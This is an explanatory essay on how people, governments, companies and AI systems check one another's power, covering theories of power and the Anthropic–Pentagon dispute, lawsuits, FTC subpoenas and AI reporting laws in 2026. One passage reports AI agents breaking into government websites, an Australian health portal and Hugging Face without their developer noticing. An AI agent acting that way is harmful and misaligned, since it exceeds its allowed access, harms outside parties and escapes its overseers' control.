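# How societal actors check one another's power when AI is advanced

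## Power, checks and the four kinds of actor

A check on power is one actor's ability to stop another actor's action, punish it, or make the action harder or more damaging for that actor. An actor is any person, group, organisation or system whose decisions others must take into account. Judges check ministers by striking down an unlawful order. Workers check an employer by walking out, and a large company can check a government by threatening to build its next factory abroad. Each check runs from one actor to another, and the check in the other direction may be much weaker. A tax office can seize a shopkeeper's goods, while the shopkeeper can do little to the tax office except vote or go to court.

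Political writers have studied checks on power for centuries, mostly with governments in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives two reasons to revisit the subject. It may strengthen some actors far more than others, and software now does work that used to require a human official or editor, such as screening benefit claims or choosing which news people see. How much AI changes these checks depends partly on how one defines power, and theorists disagree about that.

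### Power to and power over

In one sense, power is the capacity to do something, or "power to". Thomas Hobbes used this sense when he called power a person's present means to some future good. In another sense, "power over", power is a relation in which one party gives way to another. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a dispute about how the two senses are related. Some theorists, including Steven Lukes, regard "power over" as one kind of "power to", the capacity to impose one's will. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, think the two are different concepts and that it is a mistake to combine them.

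In practice, "power to" and "power over" can change separately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is a form of "power to". On that definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, such as the food supply, even if no AI system gains control of anything. Checks deal with "power over", meaning what one actor can make another do or keep it from doing.

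The standard definition of power over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). One actor has power over another insofar as it can get the other to do what it otherwise would not do. Someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would do so anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does. Dahl made this into a measure. If *w* is something A does and *x* is B's response, the amount of A's power is

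M = P(B does *x* | A does *w*) − P(B does *x* | A does not do *w*)

Dahl imagined a student, Jones, with a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail Jones for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. M is the difference between the two chances, here 0.98, and an M of zero would mean the teacher had no power over Jones.

The figure holds only for a given action and a given response. Dahl saw no valid way to combine how many people an actor can influence, in which matters, and how reliably into one measure. A professor can get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. We can't say which of them has more power until we decide how to compare the two relationships, and the same is true of a government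 and a company.

Dahl also required that A act first and B respond afterwards, but many checks work without this sequence. If a minister drops an unlawful order because the courts would strike it down, the courts have checked the minister without any judge acting. A record of who acted and who then gave way would miss this check.

### Interference and domination

Unused power is central to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Pettit distinguishes interference, in which someone obstructs another's choices, from domination, in which someone is exposed to another's unchecked power even if the other never uses it.

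The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Republicanism* works through the usual illustration, a mild-tempered slaveholder who mostly leaves the people he owns alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, they would be fairly free, and they would become freer as they learned to read his moods and please him. Pettit and other "republicans" (a school of thought unconnected with the American party) find that conclusion absurd, because the law still lets him whip them whenever he likes. A colony that its imperial ruler happens to neglect is in a similar position. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that a power able to make the American colonies pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

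*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Checks prevent domination by removing impunity. An actor that would be penalized for interfering, or that needs someone's permission, does not meet the definition, however strong it is. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, even if she asks for it sooner. Bob can then refuse her request, but only on terms she set, so he does not dominate her.

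Some republican theorists hold that power is under control when it is bound by effective rules known to everyone concerned. Others hold that the people subject to the power must control it, directly or through representatives. A state that used AI to run its welfare system, under published rules that citizens had no say in, might satisfy the first group but would not satisfy the second.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer answer that all this is a roundabout way of talking about how likely interference is. Pettit replies that interference may be unlikely because the ruler is kind or because the ruler is unable to do harm. The two cases can look identical for years, but kindness ends when the ruler has a change of heart or dies, so anyone who designs institutions has reason to care which one a population is relying on.

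Keith Dowding raised a harder difficulty, the coalition problem, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Domination* (2018) discusses. For any person, there is always some set of other people who could jointly stop that person from doing something. If that possibility alone counts as domination, everyone is always dominated and the word loses its use. Pettit and Christian List answered that a group dominates only if it can act on shared intentions, as an organisation does. Thomas Simpson pointed out that republicans also count on citizens to check governments through mass protest, often without that sort of organisation. Frank Lovett's answer is the "latent team", a group of people who have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. This seems the most useful answer because it applies to checks as well as to threats. Even a population that vastly outnumbers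 the army can check its government only if each person has some reason to expect that the others will join in.

Pettit's definition of domination applies to a single pair, such as an owner and a slave. In a whole society, an actor dominates the others if it can act against their interests and they cannot stop it, even by working together.

### Ambition against ambition

The best-known method for keeping anyone out of that position comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of the newspaper essays written to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Madison thought external provisions could not keep the branches of government in their places, so "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The people who ran each branch needed the constitutional means to resist the others, and personal motives to use them.

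A branch needs both the motive and the means to resist the others. A judge may want to resist the legislature, but Madison argued that if the legislature controls the judge's pay, the judge is independent in name only. An executive with an absolute veto has the means, but Madison feared that presidents would lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He also expected the legislature to predominate in a republic, so he proposed dividing it and strengthening the executive.

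He applied similar reasoning to society, where a majority may oppress a minority. One remedy is a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this precarious, since such a power might side with the oppressors or turn on everybody. He preferred a society with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would seldom form. He still considered dependence on the people the primary control on government, and he called everything else "auxiliary precautions".

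Madison believed that the policy of setting rival interests against one another ran through private affairs as well as public ones, which suggests it could also apply to companies. It is harder to apply to AI, because it relies on the ambition of office-holders, who lose something when another branch encroaches on their powers. An AI system that takes over an official's work has no salary or reputation at stake. Whether it resists an encroachment depends on how its developers trained it and what its operators tell it to do.

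### Four kinds of actor and five forms of power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends Madison's scheme from government to a whole society, which it divides into four kinds of actor: people (individuals and communities), the state (governmental institutions), enterprises (corporations, banks and other centres of private economic power) and a subset of AI systems. It groups organisations that fit none of these categories with whoever funds them and holds them to account, so a state-funded laboratory may be grouped with the state and a private university with enterprises. The framework assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and the paper leaves authoritarian systems to a separate inquiry.

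All four kinds of actor can use power in five forms:

| Form of power | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Allocating or withholding money, labour and other resources | A government taxes a company's profits |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and the systems that hold them | A company keeps its research data and algorithms to itself |
| Narrative | Shaping opinion and behaviour through communication | A recommender system ranks the posts that people see |
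| Authoritative | Commanding because others accept the right to command | A court gives a ruling and the parties obey |
| Physical | Using or threatening force, or restricting movement | Protesters occupy the streets of a capital |

The forms of power strengthen one another. Better data give a company a market advantage and help an army find targets. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues therefore place epistemic power upstream of the other forms, and they judge AI to be most visibly powerful in the epistemic and narrative forms. They also list the checks each kind of actor has on each of the others.

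Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* divides power differently, into political, economic, epistemic, military and technological power. It treats technology as something that actors have, whereas much of the argument about the four-actor model is over whether technology could itself be an actor.

### Whether an AI system can be an actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues start from when people in practice treat something as an actor, rather than from a theory of agency. They give three conditions: others must orient their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions or actions that call for a response, and be unable to bypass or override it easily. One of their cases is a bank's fraud detection system. The system flags a payment, the bank freezes the account, and the customer has to cope with a decision that perhaps no employee made. Markets constrain people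 at least as much but do not qualify, because a market has no clear boundary and produces no outputs that anyone could attribute to it as a unit.

Many writers see an AI system as only an instrument of whoever controls it, not as an actor in its own right. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision, whereas AI systems get their purposes from outside. It adds that developers built in the randomness that makes outputs vary, and that when a system fails to do its job, its makers adjust it as they would any tool. Cybernetic Forests' *Democracy & the AI Question* makes the political objection that talk of "the AI" firing people or blocking funds hides the humans who hold the power. Its example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which began answering unrelated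 questions with remarks about "white genocide". The essay traces this to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that their claim is about function, not personhood or consciousness. People could treat corporations as actors without believing that they have minds. Individuals and governments were already bargaining with corporations, regulating them and holding them to account, and the law followed that practice.

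The comparison with corporations is weaker when it comes to punishment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that when a company breaks the law, the humans who control it can face consequences. No AI system has legal personhood, and none has a body or human feelings through which a penalty could work. People can stop an AI system or make it expensive to run, but for now they can punish only the people and companies behind it.

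Whether a system meets the third condition depends on who is trying to bypass it, as the article's own cases show. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to pupils whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm met the condition for pupils, who could not bypass it, but not for the government, which went back to teachers' assessments after a public outcry. Amazon likewise scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The case for calling a system an actor is strongest where even its owner would struggle to withdraw it, for instance because an organisation has rebuilt its procedures and retrained its staff around it.

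The objection will also weaken as the technology changes. *AI Narrative Breakdown* limits its claim to the time before artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability across most kinds of task. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) also describes companies, states and regulators as holding almost all the decision-making power over AI now, but predicts that this arrangement will become unstable once systems pursue goals and plan independently.

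Theorists of domination are divided in the same way. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, so rule by algorithm might even reduce domination. Their argument requires that a bank's lending algorithm, for example, not simply transmit its creators' will, and that customers be able to challenge it. The *Domination* entry describes warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm cuts and who cannot contest the decision. Most republicans would say that the managers dominate the workers *through* the system. If they are right, a legal claim against the managers would be a remedy. If the managers no longer understand or direct what the system does, the workers also need a way to have it stopped.

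*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of people who differ over AI risk, found eight speakers who traced the danger to human misuse and denied that AI has a will of its own. Seven speakers on the pessimistic side feared that a few organisations, states or a single system would use concentrated AI power to control whole populations. The two camps partly share a worry about human actors, but they disagree about whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous systems or adds to it. An account of checks can leave this open, but it must cover both who controls AI systems and what the systems themselves do. On control, Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

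### Many actors under each name

"The state" and "the people" are shorthand for groups whose members have different aims. Madison's design depends on a state whose parts have separate wills, and he describes a people divided into classes, interests and sects that may want to harm one another. Chin and colleagues note more generally that a collective able to set goals may contain smaller entities that set their own. Enterprises compete with one another, and a company's board can dismiss its chief executive. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues likewise describe many AI actors, which differ in their training, their objectives and where people use them. Two companies could even have copies of the same model bargain against each other.

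Treating each kind of actor as a single unit can hide conflicts within it. One ministry may sue a company whose software another ministry cannot do without, and "the state checks enterprises" would then describe only part of the relationship. Conflicts within an actor can also check power. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have had to rely on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them. A general who refuses an order checks a president, though both belong to the state in a model with four actors.

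## How one actor checks another

A general who refuses an order has to know what the order involves, judge that it is wrong, and have some way to make the refusal effective. Most checks involve similar steps, and a failure at one step can make the others useless. For example, a regulator with the power to impose large fines cannot use it against a breach it does not know about. A newspaper may uncover the breach but have no power to do more than publish it.

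### The stages of a check

Scholars of accountability have studied these steps most closely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union officials were accountable to anyone, and needed a definition narrow enough to test. Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which may be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament or a court. In the information stage, the actor has to report and justify its conduct to the forum. In the debate stage, the forum can question the actor about the facts and about whether the conduct was legitimate. In the consequences stage, the forum passes judgement and the actor may face consequences.

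Scholars have disagreed about whether the third stage belongs in the definition. Some would say that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who require possible sanctions, since without them the actor is only volunteering information. A parliament that has not removed a minister for years, for example, can still hold ministers to account, provided that it could remove one. The consequences can also be informal. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anybody but still gets people redress. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption, lost her public standing through the publicity alone.

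The forum that judges may also differ from the one that punishes. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to end it. They report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency, and the check works only if each passes the pressure on. For a similar reason, Bovens does not treat transparency as accountability. If an agency merely publishes its records, nobody in particular has to read or act on them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen as saying that accountability involves building the capability to impose sanctions as well as using it.

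Many checks don't involve accountability in this sense. Customers can boycott a company, for example, without having a right to an explanation from it. But they still have to find out what the company is doing, decide whether they object, and have something to withhold, so the three stages still help in looking for weak points in these checks.

The disputes of 2026 between American AI companies and public authorities point to three more requirements. The checker must want to act, which is why Madison called for personal motives as well as constitutional means. It must also act in time and be able to withstand retaliation. Retaliation is a much greater worry for a company that refuses its own government than for a parliament that questions an official.

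### Twelve directions

Each of the four kinds of actor can check the other three, which makes twelve directional checks. The table condenses Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' examples of all twelve. The actor in the left-hand column checks the actors named along the top.

| | People | The state | Enterprises | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | – | Voting, protest, civil disobedience, juries that refuse to convict | Consumer choice, strikes, bad publicity, lawsuits | Refusing to use them, steering them through prompts, union campaigns against their use |
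| **The state** | Law enforcement, surveillance, coercion | – | Regulation, antitrust cases, taxes, control of procurement | Laws, bans, export controls, nationalisation, kill switches |
| **Enterprises** | Product design, prices, availability, targeted marketing | Lobbying, capture of regulators, private ownership of infrastructure such as cloud computing, donations | – | Developing and owning them, controlling training data, limiting capabilities |
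| **AI systems** | Manipulating choices, eroding attention, polarising norms | Outpacing regulation, spreading misinformation, gaming official systems | Automating decisions, manipulating prices, displacing labour, disrupting markets | – |

No check in the table is matched by an equally strong one in the opposite direction. The police can arrest a citizen today, but the citizen can vote only every few years, and that vote has an effect only when combined with many others. The state can order a company to act and fine it for refusing, while the company mostly has to persuade officials or withhold something they want. People can refuse to use an AI system they dislike, but this achieves little if the system belongs to their bank or benefits office. The table doesn't show how strong each check is, which requires a separate scoring method.

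The bottom row is the weakest part of the scheme. A check stops an action, punishes it or makes it harder, and several of these entries do none of these things. Misinformation is a harm, and outpacing regulation is a way to escape the state's check. So is capturing regulators, which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list under enterprises. An AI system does check someone when it refuses a task or blocks a payment, but for now its owner can usually change that behaviour. The state can ban a system and its developer can withdraw it, and the system cannot legally object to either.

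The scheme also leaves out enterprises' power to sue the state, although it includes people's power to sue enterprises. In 2026, the most consequential check an AI company used against the American government was a lawsuit. Courts are part of the state, so such a suit works by using one part of the state to check another.

### An export order and a request

On 12 June 2026, the United States Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, though no such system officially exists. An executive order issued in June disclaimed any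 licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

The June order was a quick and effective check by the state on a company, and its consequence was severe. Anthropic could not sell its best products for almost three weeks. The public's check on the state failed because outsiders had too little information to judge whether officials used the power well. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details of the framework. Without them, it is hard to tell what a company must show before it may release a model, or whether officials hold every company to the same standard.

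The GPT-5.6 case shows how a government can check a company with a request instead of an order. A company that receives such a request knows the government has stronger tools, even if nobody mentions them. By Dahl's measure, the government's power over OpenAI is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the request, but nobody outside OpenAI can observe what it would have done. A request also leaves courts little to review. If officials ask for a delay and the company agrees, a customer or rival who thinks the delay is unjustified has no formal decision to challenge.

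### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the year's best-documented case, a company checked the state. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

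These terms gave Anthropic a contractual check on the state, but the company had almost no information with which to enforce it. Anthropic could not see the prompts that the department's staff typed, so it would have had to learn of any breach from someone else. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. When the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department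 had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

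The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The department gave its written reasons afterwards, in a memorandum of 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael described Claude as a black box in the hands of a "hostile party". He complained that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and a role in approving operations, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

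The government has a serious argument that a supplier able to approve or refuse particular operations would hold unaccountable power, since voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but do not elect Anthropic. Michael's evidence for such a role was a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to the prohibitions. Amodei replied that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at a later hearing that a government that dislikes a product can choose not to buy it.

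That reply seems right as long as the government can turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, which suggests the government could. But the department also gave itself months to replace Claude, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Officials apparently still needed the product, which gave Anthropic leverage.

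### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), because Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes. It challenged one designation, along with the announcements of 27 February, in Lin's court in California. It challenged the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

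Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, but on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

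On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including that the government had punished it for protected speech. Under the legal test for retaliation, the company first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway.

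The government said that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. The Northern District of California found otherwise, partly because the same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. No one in government had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The official reasons also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim, and the government's lawyers came to rely instead on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

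Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalty, and that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who welcomed the ruling and said Anthropic still wanted to work with the government.

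Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not overstepped his authority under the statute or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Henderson had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Katsas had said that the department would need a new model within three months and that it would be totally different from the one before the court, so evidence about the current Claude was of limited use.

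On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

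For now the two rulings leave each side with part of what it wanted. Lin's ruling went against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. The appeals court upheld the designation, which still keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain and, MeriTalk reported in April, stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Michael could therefore insist after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported. Neither court required the department to accept Anthropic's terms.

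Judged by the stages of information, debate and consequences, the lawsuits did far better than the contract had. They forced the government to hand over its record, including documents that Anthropic had not seen before it sued. Anthropic had no hearing before the penalty, so the debate took place afterwards, in court. The consequences depended on which court decided. Lin's injunction also depended on the government obeying it, since a judge commands no armed force, and officials complied for more than five months.

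The courts' speed made a large difference. By the time of the injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. The injunction prevented most of that. The appeals court's decision came almost seven months after the designation, which Katsas reckoned was enough time for two new generations of models.

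Trade associations told Lin that their members, who sell to the government, feared the same treatment without any findings or hearing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a similar argument from Anthropic, that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In the appeals court, employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in their personal capacities, and four technology associations filed a joint brief, both of which are ways to object without exposing any one firm.

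Willingness to refuse was also rare. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, although they had the same legal freedom to do so. Anthropic's refusal made the department's choice harder and kept Claude from being used for two purposes, but it didn't limit what officials could do with another company's model.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and a reporting law

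Public authorities also used lawsuits, a slower and more familiar tool, against AI companies. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press describes the cases in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

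In most American states the attorney general is elected, and so has a political reason to take up such complaints, as well as a public budget to pursue them. The suits therefore partly make up for the weakness of individual users, few of whom could afford years of litigation. But the suits are slow. They concern harm that the plaintiffs say has already happened, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the versions of ChatGPT involved before any judgement.

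The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began by demanding information from AI companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had opened over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

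A subpoena is stronger than a request because the recipient cannot simply decline. It also burdens the recipient before anyone has found a violation, so officials could use an investigation to punish a critic as well as to protect consumers. In this case the FTC approached both OpenAI, which had a deal with the Pentagon, and Anthropic, which had lost its deal. Retaliation is therefore a less plausible explanation, though still a possible one.

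*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) draws on press reports to describe how OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and then left the case off its published list of incidents.

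In July the company's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a large platform for open AI models. Görgen cites a report that OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the attack that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The warning reached people who could have acted on it, but the check failed because they were unwilling to.

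New York's RAISE Act addresses the first stage. From 1 January 2027, developers of the most advanced models will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has already opened registration for these developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for incident reports. An Illinois law will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

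A duty to report an incident to the authorities meets Bovens's objection to mere transparency, because a particular forum receives the information and has grounds to ask questions. But the fines are small. A first violation of the RAISE Act carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Companies may worry more about the publicity. A reporting deadline also doesn't help when a company fails to notice an incident, as OpenAI failed to notice the intrusions that Transluce found.

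### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump also signed. Görgen, a critic of the agreement, reports that its supporters called it "morally binding". The accord encourages companies to set up internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

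Deadlines were announced on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are settled.

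The accord provides for information, since an outside auditor may well find things that managers would prefer to overlook, but the findings go to the company's own board. The board is a forum of sorts because it can question and dismiss the chief executive. However, it answers to shareholders, who may profit from a faster release. Like the accord's auditor, the audit offices in Bovens's account have no power to punish, but they report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister, and the accord has no equivalent of that parliament.

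Its defenders can point to its speed, since the six companies promised to have auditors within about three months of the signing, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The promises may also become indirectly enforceable. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and a company that advertised an outside audit but never held one might face a deception claim.

A joint agreement also weakens each signatory's motive to criticise the other. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" while the Australian intrusion and others were in the news. A president who has signed an agreement with an industry has some stake in its success, and the companies have reason to stay on good terms with a government that can take their models off the market. The most likely critics are outside the agreement, among state governments, journalists and independent laboratories.

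### Legal rights and bargaining strength

Some of these checks rested on a legal power or right, and others only on what one side could do to the other or withhold from it. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| Check | What it rested on | What held | What failed or remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department on Anthropic | Legal power | Speed and consequences | Public information about the framework |
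| Government on OpenAI (GPT-5.6) | Bargaining strength, with legal powers in reserve | OpenAI complied | No formal decision to contest |
| Anthropic's terms for the Department of War | Contract, then refusal to sell | The will to refuse | Information about use; protection from retaliation |
| Anthropic's lawsuits | Legal right | Information and debate; consequences in California | Consequences in the D.C. Circuit, pending a rehearing request |
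| State attorneys general on OpenAI | Legal right to sue | The will to act | Speed; no judgement yet |
| FTC on Anthropic and OpenAI | Legal power | The power to compel information | No finding yet |
| RAISE Act | Legal duty from 2027 | A set deadline for reports | Small fines; untested |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Dates for audits | No outside forum; no stated consequences |

The law let the government act faster than Anthropic could. The Commerce Department could take two models off the market before arguing its case, while Anthropic had to persuade a judge before it got any protection. Lin took 17 days, which is fast for litigation, but an actor with fewer lawyers or less cash might not have lasted until the ruling.

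Bargaining strength works without a court, but it lasts only as long as the other side lacks a good alternative. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms because it had other customers, and the department could accept the refusal because it had other suppliers. Hegseth's order to contractors was an attempt to weaken Anthropic's position by taking away its other customers. Lin's injunction let Anthropic keep refusing by preventing ruinous losses. It could not get Anthropic the terms it wanted, because no company has a right to a military contract on its own conditions.

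## Dependence as a source of checks

Anthropic and the Department of War could each refuse the other's terms because each had somewhere else to go. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), built a general theory of power on this point. He proposed that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can supply, and less the more easily B could get it elsewhere, taking into account the expense and effort of switching. A builder who badly wants a loan depends heavily on the only bank in town, and much less once three more banks open. Emerson did not specify exactly how these two factors combine, so the rule gives the direction of a change in power but not its size.

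Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Like Dahl, he treated power as a property of a relationship rather than of an actor. A can gain power over B just by cutting off B's alternatives, as Hegseth's order to contractors would have done to Anthropic.

Threats fit the rule less well. Emerson thought that dependence covered most forms of power, and one can say that a person held at gunpoint depends on the gunman for survival. But for studying checks, it is clearer to separate what an actor can withhold from the harm it can inflict. Both are leverage, and an actor may lose one while keeping the other.

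### Four ways to rebalance

Emerson illustrated a shift in power with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They take turns and neither dominates. Then a third child moves in and makes friends with A but not B. A now needs B less, and B gradually starts agreeing to whatever A proposes, although B has not changed.

The weaker party can respond in four ways. Suppose a hospital relies on one company's diagnostic software, and the company keeps raising its price. The hospital can reduce its need for the software by having its doctors make more diagnoses themselves. It can find another supplier. It can form a coalition with other hospitals to negotiate a single contract. Or it can give the company status, for example by becoming its showcase customer, so that the company would lose prestige if the relationship ended.

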